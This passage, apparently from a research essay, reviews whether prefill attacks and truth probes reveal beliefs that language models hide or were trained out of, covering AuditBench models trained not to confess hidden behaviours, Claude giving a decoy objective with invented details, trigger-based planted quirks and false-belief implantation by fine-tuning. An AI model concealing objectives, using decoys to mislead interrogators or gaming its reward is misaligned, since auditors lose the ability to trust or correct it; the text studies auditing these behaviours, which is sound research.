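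They describe the taboo model as highly sensitive to the prefix too, but all ten of its prefills scored 0%, and adding noise to the activations raised the best score to only 2%. So only the gender models clearly show that the results depend on wording.

That is still enough to make a single continuation hard to interpret. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have learned "female" or "male", and the model errs equally often in both directions. If the model writes "female" after the best prefill, the probability that it learned "female" rises to 88%. If it writes "female" after the prefill that scored 53.3%, the probability rises to only 53%. A failure is similarly uninformative, since results from the worst prefill would have suggested that the model knew nothing.

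The gender models also show why testing a prefill on one model is not enough. A prefill that made every model write "female" would score 100% on the version trained to assume a woman and 0% on the other. An experimenter who had only the first version would think the prefill was perfect. Likewise, a prefill that always produces 350°F will look very successful on a cake model whose secret is 350°F.

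These researchers knew the secrets, so they could tell which prefills worked. Choosing the prefill that produces the most reversions in the cake model would assume that reversions are correct, which the experiment is supposed to test.

### A forced model may name the wrong secret

The taboo model seldom refused after a prefill, but it seldom gave the right word either. It often named a wrong one, such as "secret". A prefill can therefore get a model past its refusal without getting the truth, and someone who didn't know the answer could easily have reported the wrong word as a discovery.

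The researchers did better when they asked for the secret word in another language and used the same prefill. They suggest that training had suppressed the English word "gold" but not its translations. Similarly, a cake model might never write "350°F" after a prefill but still write "175°C". An experimenter should try both units before concluding that the old answer is gone.

*Spilling the Beans* found another way a forced answer can go wrong. The researchers gave models objectives in the system prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost more, and told the models to keep these confidential. They divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations.

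Inserting an invented earlier turn recovered none of the secret details from GPT-4.1 and up to 71% of them from Claude Sonnet 4. A prefilled response containing the words "My secret objective is" recovered all of them from Claude. However, Claude revealed up to 40% without any inserted text, so some of this success may reflect its greater tendency to disclose secrets.

The researchers then gave Claude a decoy, a harmless objective it could offer if it accidentally revealed that it had a second one. Claude mentioned the decoy in at least 94% of interrogations after the prefilled response, and the share of true details recovered fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks. The prefill made Claude name an objective, and the decoy was the easiest one to name, so Claude often completed the sentence with the decoy and invented details to go with it. It still tended to tell the truth by the last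 question.

These secrets also differ in how easily a model could name them by chance. One objective was to share the user's location with a particular email address. A model without that objective would almost never produce the address, so recovering it is strong evidence even without a control. "350°F" is much weaker evidence because it's the standard answer, and a model could write it for any of the reasons described in earlier sections.

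### Models trained not to confess

The models discussed so far had limited training in keeping their secrets, or were only told to keep them. For a harder test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All of them then learned not to confess, including in reply to prefills.

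An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it write prefills made almost no difference, partly because it often prefilled words the model would probably have written anyway.

The success rate rose to 51.6% when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prefills at a time. In one set of models trained on documents, the investigator identified opposition to AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs with these prefills, compared with 1 of 16 with ordinary chat.

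Nearly all of the improvement came from models trained on documents. For models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, none of the tools, including prefills, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The cake model learned its answer from question-and-answer pairs, so the models trained on conversations are the closer comparison.

The successes with document-trained models are also somewhat ambiguous. The best tool for those models was plain text completion without a chat template, which reached 86.6% in models with the weaker training against confession. These models had learned from thousands of documents about their own behaviour, so they may have been writing more of those documents rather than confessing as the assistant.

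Prefills had limited success in an earlier audit too. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues say that three of four human auditing teams discovered the objective, but *Spilling the Beans* reports that prefills recovered only partial hints.

AuditBench can't provide a false-positive rate for prefills because every model in it has a secret. A run can also count as a success when nine of its ten guesses are wrong. The results for another tool, which pushed the models' activations towards honesty, show why false positives matter. The models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3% as it followed these false leads.

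### Openings that presuppose a secret

Some prefills almost guarantee an admission of some kind. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) used twelve openings such as "Yes. One weird tendency is that under some conditions I". A model can hardly finish that sentence by denying that it has any weird tendencies.

They used the openings to search for ways of steering a Qwen3-14B model into describing its hidden behaviour, replying in French whenever a rare string appeared in the prompt. The best of 126 settings produced a clear description in 8.3% of prefilled continuations (3 of 36), but in 0.4% of replies without a prefill. They attribute the drop to the missing prefill. Some of it may have other causes, because the prefilled sample was small, they had picked the setting for its high score, and the two tests used different judges.

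Another of their models shows a larger effect. They had trained it to add poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and it never correctly described its behaviour in reply to ordinary questions. With the prefilled openings, it did so for at least 7 of the 12 questions. (They don't report this rate directly, but it had to be at least that high because steering later reduced it by 58 percentage points.)

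This result may reflect good sensitivity, but "I sometimes give harmful advice" is also a plausible way for any language model to finish a sentence about its own strange behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński didn't try these openings on a model without a hidden behaviour, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

Their other experiments suggest what a clean model might say. They trained small add-ons, called adapters, to make models report their own behaviour, using 37 openings, including "Yes. A quirk worth flagging is that every so often I". Across seven models with hidden behaviours and one without, the adapted models claimed a distinctive behaviour they didn't have in 29% of replies. Human and AI raters checked a sample, which raised the estimate to 35%.

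An older adapter, trained on models with planted behaviours, did this in 59% of replies. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied this adapter to the model with nothing hidden, most of its wrong answers were invented quirks. Neither adapter needed a prefill during testing, so these figures only suggest what a prefill would do. Claude Opus 4's claim about making paperclips, described earlier, is a direct example of a prefill's effect.

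Scoring can add false positives. Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested a method that gives the model a second "honest persona", which reviews the model's answer after some inserted text. For 44 of 100 questions, an automated judge accepted at least one of the French-switching model's replies as a correct description, but none of the accepted text mentioned French or France. In the examples they inspected, the model admitted to "hidden behavioral patterns" without saying what they were. Experimenters should therefore decide in advance how specific an answer must be. For the cake model, a correct answer should at least include a temperature.

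### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that 20 models in a group of 100 have a secret, and that a prefill produces that secret in 90% of the models that have it and 30% of the models that don't.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models with the secret | 18 | 2 |
| 80 models without it | 24 | 56 |

Only 18 of the 42 positive results are correct, so a positive result means a 43% chance that the model has the secret. Negative results are more reliable, since only 2 of the 58 (about 3%) are wrong.

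Repeating the test with the same opening helps less than it would if the errors were independent, in which case a second positive result would raise the probability from 43% to 69%. A clean model that gives the secret because the opening suggests it will probably give it again. It would be better to use several openings that make different suggestions.

For a positive result to mean a 90% chance that a model has a secret, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 30% to 2.5%. Even if no clean model gave a positive result, an experimenter would need to test about 120 of them to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.5%. By comparison, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* used three taboo models and two gender models.

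Researchers can measure false positives in this kind of work. *Spilling the Beans* trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes, then questioned it both with and without a hidden objective. The model falsely admitted to having one in at most 1% of cases. The paper reports no such control for the prefilled response it used on Claude.

### Secret-keeping is not the same as changing one's mind

These experiments show that prefills can sometimes recover knowledge that a model uses but has learned to withhold. If developers had trained the cake model to use 350°F privately but say 450°F, a prefill might well reveal the 350°F figure. But the models in these experiments were known to have secrets, so the results estimate how often prefills reveal suppressed knowledge, not how often a reversion is due to suppression.

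Even that estimate may not apply to the cake model. The secret-keeping models mostly refuse or deny, and a prefill can skip a refusal more easily than a trained answer such as 450°F, so the method could be much less sensitive on the cake model.

The evidence lacks a comparison with a model trained to revise a belief. Such a model could be the second version in the two-version test proposed in the previous section. The first cake model would say 450°F but keep using 350°F when it plans recipes or works out baking times, and the second would learn to use 450°F for everything.

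If the first version reverted in 90% of continuations and the second in 5%, the likelihood ratio would be 18, and a reversion would be good evidence that the belief had been suppressed rather than changed. If the second version reverted in 80%, the ratio would be about 1.1, and a reversion would be almost no evidence of this, even if the method nearly always found planted secrets.

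## What else would a model have to do for a reversion to count as belief?

Suppose researchers found a neutral prefill that produced 350°F almost only in models that had kept the old answer in some form. A reversion would then be good evidence that the old answer had survived. To call that answer a belief, we would also need to know how it affects the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

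The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes two main approaches to belief. Representationalists hold that believing something involves storing a representation of it in the mind. Dispositionalists hold that believing something consists in being disposed to act as if it were true. The prefill method seems to suit representationalism better, since a prefill that retrieves 350°F suggests that the number is stored. But representationalists also require the stored representation to play the right role, such as being available for inference and planning. A number that appears only after a prefill may fail that condition too.

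Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives a detailed version of dispositionalism in which believing something is just matching the stereotype for that belief closely enough. The stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that people associate with the belief. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, look there when they want one, feel surprised if there is none, and conclude that the fridge isn't empty. A person fits the stereotype better the more of these dispositions they have and the more central those dispositions are, but no single one is necessary or sufficient.

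A reversion therefore isn't enough to establish a belief, however reliably it occurs. It shows only one disposition, to write 350°F after certain words.

Some of the dispositions in the stereotype, such as feeling surprised, involve conscious experience. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, sets these aside for machines by defining "belief*", with an asterisk. A language model has a belief* in a claim if it does the following:

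- states the claim consistently when asked about it;
- often uses the claim when it is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance of it;
- commonly draws the conclusions that follow from it;
- remains fairly stable in all of this unless it meets new evidence.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models did not generally meet these conditions because they changed their answers too easily, although they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the conditions are of more lasting interest than his verdict.

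The fine-tuned cake model might still have a belief* in 350°F, even though it answers 450°F whenever anybody asks, because a believer can sometimes have an excuse for saying the wrong thing.

### Which answer is the exception?

Dispositions show only when nothing interferes. Schwitzgebel's example is Joe, who knows there is beer in his fridge but won't tell a thirsty guest because he is too stingy to share. His silence doesn't count against the belief. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions.

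Each side of the argument about reversions can excuse the answer that doesn't fit its view. If training changed the model's belief, the prefill may excuse "350°F", because someone else wrote the model's opening words and the continuation is no more revealing than an actor's scripted lines. If the original belief is only hidden, the training may excuse "450°F", as stinginess excuses Joe, and the prefill removes that obstacle.

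Schwitzgebel doesn't think any rule can settle all such cases, but notes that an excused deviation is usually limited to the circumstances that excuse it. Once the guest has left, Joe will act as if there is beer in his fridge. It is therefore useful to ask how far each of the cake model's answers extends beyond the circumstances that are supposed to explain it. The table shows what to look for in tests that use no prefill.

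| Test | Belief revised | Belief hidden | One example of in-between believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a direct question | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| Write the program for a smart oven | 450°F | 350°F | 450°F |
| Check a recipe that lists 450°F | Finds no error | Finds an error | Finds an error |
| Estimate how long a bakery's ovens last | Assumes hot ovens | Assumes ordinary ovens | Varies with the wording |

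If the model gives 350°F only after prefills, a reversion is weak evidence against the trained assertion of 450°F. The reversion fits a wider pattern of dispositions favouring 350°F if the model gives 450°F only in direct answers. But the other tests would already have revealed that pattern, so the prefill would add little.

One of the patterns Schwitzgebel lists resembles what prefill researchers have in mind. A patient may assert something under hypnosis that they won't admit even to themselves, while also showing symptoms that fit the belief. A forced continuation is at best like the statement under hypnosis, so the experimenter still has to find the model's equivalent of the symptoms.

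How much a reversion counts also depends on why we want to know what the model believes. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes will never write the opening words of its replies, so a reversion after a prefill hardly matters to them. It matters more to a developer whose software edits the model's earlier messages and sends them back.

### When there is nothing further to find out

Some sets of dispositions don't fit either description. Schwitzgebel imagines Geraldine, who sincerely tells a friend that her son doesn't smoke marijuana but grows suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Saying that her belief changes with the situation leaves unclear what she believes when she is at work and not thinking about him. Middling confidence doesn't describe her either, because she is confident of opposite things on the two occasions.

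Schwitzgebel thinks Geraldine is between believing and not believing, and that once we have described her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he says the same of people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as though they weren't.

Suppose the cake model gives 450°F in 95% of ordinary answers and 350°F in 80% of continuations after a neutral prefill. Averaging these figures into a single degree of confidence would hide the fact that the model's answer depends on how the turn begins. The question of which temperature it believes "underneath" may then have no answer, even for someone who can inspect every weight.

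A representationalist could reply that the model stores both temperatures and retrieves them under different conditions. The philosophical disagreement is real, but both sides would expect the same behaviour from the model, and an experimenter can report it without settling the dispute.

### Whose dispositions count?

A pattern of dispositions has to belong to something. If the believer is the whole model, then everything it writes in any author's voice counts as evidence of its dispositions. It would have mixed dispositions on nearly every disputed subject, and in-between believing would be too common to be interesting. This is another reason to ask what the assistant persona believes rather than what the whole model believes.

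Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs. Each quasi-agent is tied to the memory of a conversation and is distinct from the abstract model and the hardware that runs it. On this view, an ordinary conversation and a prefilled one would involve different quasi-agents, so a reversion in one would not directly show what the quasi-agent in the other quasi-believed.

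Experimenters can partly deal with this by copying one conversation at a fixed point and continuing each copy differently. One copy gets a direct question, another gets a recipe to check, and a third gets a prefill. The copies share a history, so any difference between them comes from what the experimenter added or from random sampling.

### Implanting a false belief on purpose

Slocum and colleagues tried to make models believe false claims, then checked how much of the usual pattern of belief came with each claim. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat the claim as true.

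They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true, including background and consequences. A language model turned this into 40,000 documents of many kinds, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict these documents, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages that kept it from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. For comparison, they tried persuasive system prompts and direct edits to the weights.

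The researchers implanted 24 false claims and tested the three properties that they require of a belief.

- **Generality.** For the cake claim, they asked for smart-oven software, safety rules for commercial kitchens and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** They asked the model to find errors in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
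- **Internal representation.** They used truth probes to compare the model's activations for the claim with those for true statements.

Testing only generality would have been misleading, because models that had the claim in a system prompt used it in software and estimates much as the document-trained models did. But the prompted models often gave it up under pressure, whereas the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. The directly edited models did poorly throughout. So a cake model that used 450°F in a recipe program might still be following something like an instruction, and experimenters would also need to test whether it keeps the claim when challenged.

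Giving the models more time to think made little difference. In one example, a document-trained Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F, so a scorer shouldn't count every mention of the old temperature as a reversion. However, the researchers found that models rarely changed an answer they had settled on early in their reasoning. Long reasoning may therefore partly measure consistency with the model's own first sentences.

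Plausibility mattered a lot. Invented events from around the end of the training data were the easiest to implant, and claims that contradict basic science were the most fragile. A study that finds reversions only for absurd claims may have shown that absurd claims are hard to teach, which is less interesting than showing that models have a general tendency to hide beliefs.

### Two kinds of truth probe

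Slocum and colleagues first trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false.

Most claims passed the standard probe, except the most absurd ones, whether they came from documents or a prompt. Yet the prompted models were the ones that readily dropped their claims when challenged. The probe can therefore classify the 450°F claim as true in a model that would abandon it after a little pressure.

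The researchers' adversarial probe was a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 true claims they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. With the other implanted falsehoods to learn from, the probe identified most of those left out. It missed all the false events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it.

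The model may have believed even the claims that the probe caught. Slocum and colleagues say that high accuracy suggests the representations "know" which claims are false, but they warn that claims can be distinguishable without being disbelieved. The implanted true claims are a useful control, because a probe that only detected artificial training would have misclassified them. Even so, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. A model might represent 450°F as surprising and still treat it as true.

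*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. A successful probe is mainly evidence of accuracy, since it can pick up information that the model never uses. An experimenter could test use in the cake model by changing the representation that the probe reads and checking whether the temperature in the oven software changes with it.

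### Would Darwin defend the aether?

The study closest to the problem of reversions combines truth probes with prefills. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* whether models that play historical characters also take on the characters' beliefs. They used ten historical figures and five generic characters from the past. For instance, a model playing Darwin should accept that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, an idea physicists have since rejected.

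For each character, they wrote claims of several kinds, with 120 of each kind. Three kinds matter most here.

- **Era-believed** claims are false, but the character would have accepted them.
- **Era-false** claims are also false and cover matching topics, but the character would have rejected them.
- **Era-true** claims are true, and the character would have accepted them.

The researchers rewrote each claim as a first-person statement and inserted it in the assistant's turn. They then added a user message, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and used a judge model to classify whether the reply defended the claim. In another test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

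The methods for creating characters included ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice. A deeper method, Open Character Training, taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trained it on self-descriptions written as that character.

For comparison, they also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow but harmful material makes it behave badly much more widely. The material here was bad medical advice. The claims for this model included denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. The figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

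| Training | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning as a character | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model sound like the character but hardly moved its scores. (The paper also gives the +0.12 as the gap between era-believed and era-false claims, so it may not measure quite the same thing as the other two figures.)

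After Open Character Training, the model was also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that its character could not have known. We would expect this if the training changed a wider set of dispositions, but an actor staying in character would also deny those facts.

### What the matched claims rule out

The ordinary fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of era-true claims, 14.2% of era-believed claims and 0.5% of era-false ones. Since the claims all appeared in the same place and were followed by the same challenge, these differences rule out several simple explanations.

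If the models defended whatever appeared in their turn, they would have defended era-false claims about as often as era-believed ones. If they gave in to any challenge, they would not have defended most of the true claims. Truth alone can't explain the results, because era-believed and era-false claims are equally false. The contrast remained after deeper training, when the models defended 62% of era-believed claims and 13.5% of era-false ones.

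The other explanations remain possible. An era-false claim is one the character would almost never make, so it is also the most off-policy of the three kinds of text. A model that rejected text in proportion to how off-policy it was could produce the same ranking without believing anything. Role-play could also explain the ranking, because a good actor playing Darwin would defend the aether and reject claims that Darwin rejected. The rise from 14.2% to 62.3% could therefore reflect stronger belief or better role-play.

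The challenge's mention of experts may also cue the model's usual role as a present-day assistant, since modern experts reject the aether. However, Sturgeon and colleagues found that models often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. That makes a complete change of author less likely, but the model may have switched to a version of the character with the old manner and modern knowledge.

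The challenge test is itself a forced continuation, because the experimenter invents the claim being challenged and inserts it as an earlier turn. If the cake model replaces an inserted "450°F" with 350°F, it may do so because the text is unfamiliar or because the user expressed doubt. Using this test to confirm an earlier reversion repeats the original method with a different prompt, so both results may share the same confound.

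A better test would let the model make the claim itself. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* does this by asking the model whether a claim is accurate and then objecting twice. It counts the claim as believed only if the model asserts it both at the start and at the end. The model may still defend its own answer out of consistency.

### Could the probes be measuring plausibility?

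Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether their two kinds of evidence agreed about individual claims. Within a character, the average correlation between a claim's probe score and whether the model defended it was 0.21. The defence rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it.

The correlation was positive for 14 of the 15 characters, so it is probably real, but it is weak. A correlation of 0.21 means the scores account for only about 4% of the variation in defence, which is far too little to predict whether a model will stand by a particular claim.

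The correlation might not involve belief at all. True statements are usually more plausible than false ones, so a probe trained to separate them could learn to measure plausibility, or how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Plausible falsehoods would then get high scores and also be easier to defend. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score of era-believed claims by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they must have averaged about 0.38 in the original model, before anyone trained it to play a character. That is well above the average false statement, which gives some reason to suspect that the probe measures plausibility.

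The researchers have three replies.

- **The correlation survives a change of measure.** It remains when they replace a claim's score with the amount by which training moved that score. This largely removes the plausibility that the claim had at the start, and is their best reply. But training on a character's answers could also make that character's claims more likely as text.
- **The probe doesn't simply detect what the character would say.** The direction in the activations that separates era-believed from era-false claims is almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This answers a narrower objection, since a claim can be plausible for reasons unrelated to any character.
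- **Unrelated context doesn't have the same effect.** When they built a character from facts in the prompt, neutral facts or a mixture of facts about other characters did not reproduce the selective shift. The shift therefore depends on the character, but it could still be a shift in what the model expects to read.

A more direct test would pair true and false claims whose wording is equally probable under the model, then check whether the probe can still tell them apart. Until researchers run this test on the cake model, a high score for 350°F would be weak evidence of a hidden belief, because 350°F is also the number that most often follows "bake the cake at".

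### Harm as a check on role-play

Behavioural tests have a similar weakness, because a model can pass many of them by pretending. In an experiment described in a forum post, Llama 3.3 70B was told that a claim was false and instructed to answer as if it were true. The model still scored 100% on four common tests of belief.

The post suggested using harm to tell belief from pretence. Developers train models to avoid harming people in almost any context. A model that is only playing along should therefore stop when continuing would injure the user, while a model that believes the claim has no reason to stop.

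In a first attempt, the post's author trained the model on documents describing bleach as an effective sports drink, then asked it questions as a user who planned to drink bleach undiluted. The model seldom approved. The highest approval rate, about 20%, came from the untrained model when it was told to pretend, the opposite of what the test was meant to show. The document-trained model had not learned the claim very well, so we can't tell much from its refusals about whether a well-trained model would believe it.

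A reply to the post proposed a better design, in which the claim is harmless alone and dangerous only in combination with something else. For example, researchers could teach a model that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. The documents would be easier to generate, and the model's training against harm would be less likely to interfere with learning the claim.

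The check still depends on harm avoidance being stronger than role-play, which isn't always the case. In the same author's tests, DeepSeek-R1 complied with a harmful request even after the prompt had labelled the scenario as fictional and the model's reasoning had acknowledged this. A model might also believe a claim but refuse out of general caution. The result is most informative when a model gives dangerous advice that follows from the claim but refuses the same request when instructed to pretend.

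### Beliefs that a prompt can switch on

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to remove the difference between believing a claim and following a prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim inside a special tag. They wanted the model to treat any new claim in that tag as something it already knew.

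The belief rate was the share of replies that acted on a claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims absent from training, it rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model also used new claims in causal reasoning and estimates. Under repeated objections, though, it gave up a claim more often than a model trained on documents about that claim alone.

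A few words in the context can switch on a broad pattern of behaviour that disappears when they are removed. The model didn't hold the claim, even secretly, before the tag appeared. A prefill might likewise create dispositions that favour 350°F for the length of one conversation, so tests in that same conversation can't show that the belief was there beforehand.

The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. While the model answered, they counted words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the lens's output. The original model showed many of these words when its prompt contained a false claim, but the trained model showed few, about as many as for true claims. Unlike a truth probe, this method doesn't need labelled true and false statements, but it could still miss disbelief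 that isn't linked to those words.

In a further stage, they rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose again, but the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may simply have learned not to mention where the claim came from. Prefill tests would have the same problem. If developers trained the cake model until it stopped reverting, the absence of reversions would no longer be evidence that its belief had changed.

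### Training on answers can change more than answers

The argument for hidden belief assumes that training can change a model's replies without changing the belief behind them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found that the effects of such training can extend far beyond its examples. They trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but almost never named the belief.

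The models then answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, choosing between replies on topics the training had not covered, such as coping, memory and the causes of events. All ten models chose the trained belief more often, by an average of 14 to 24 percentage points.

Several controls support the claim that a particular belief had spread. Neutral reactions to the same events did not reproduce the shift. The shift was still 15 points on the one-third of questions whose matching answers had the smallest advantage in similarity to the training text. A general tendency to be positive or negative explained only part of the shift. The size of the shift also depended on how the reactions were presented. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet.

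A model playing an insecure character would also choose insecure answers on a questionnaire, so the effect on an unrelated task is more striking. Models trained to believe they were incapable said "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly. They did so about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, although their training was about matters such as late buses.

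A fact about oven temperature is less like a character trait than a belief about oneself is, so the effects of training on one fact may not spread in the same way. But these results mean that experimenters can't assume the cake model's training changed only what it says about cakes. They also suggest another way a prefill could mislead. A model that has learned to think of itself as incapable might answer "I don't know" to the oven question, then write 350°F after an experimenter supplies the opening words. It would have had the right temperature all along, but a trained belief about its own ability would have kept it from answering, without any suppressed belief about cakes.
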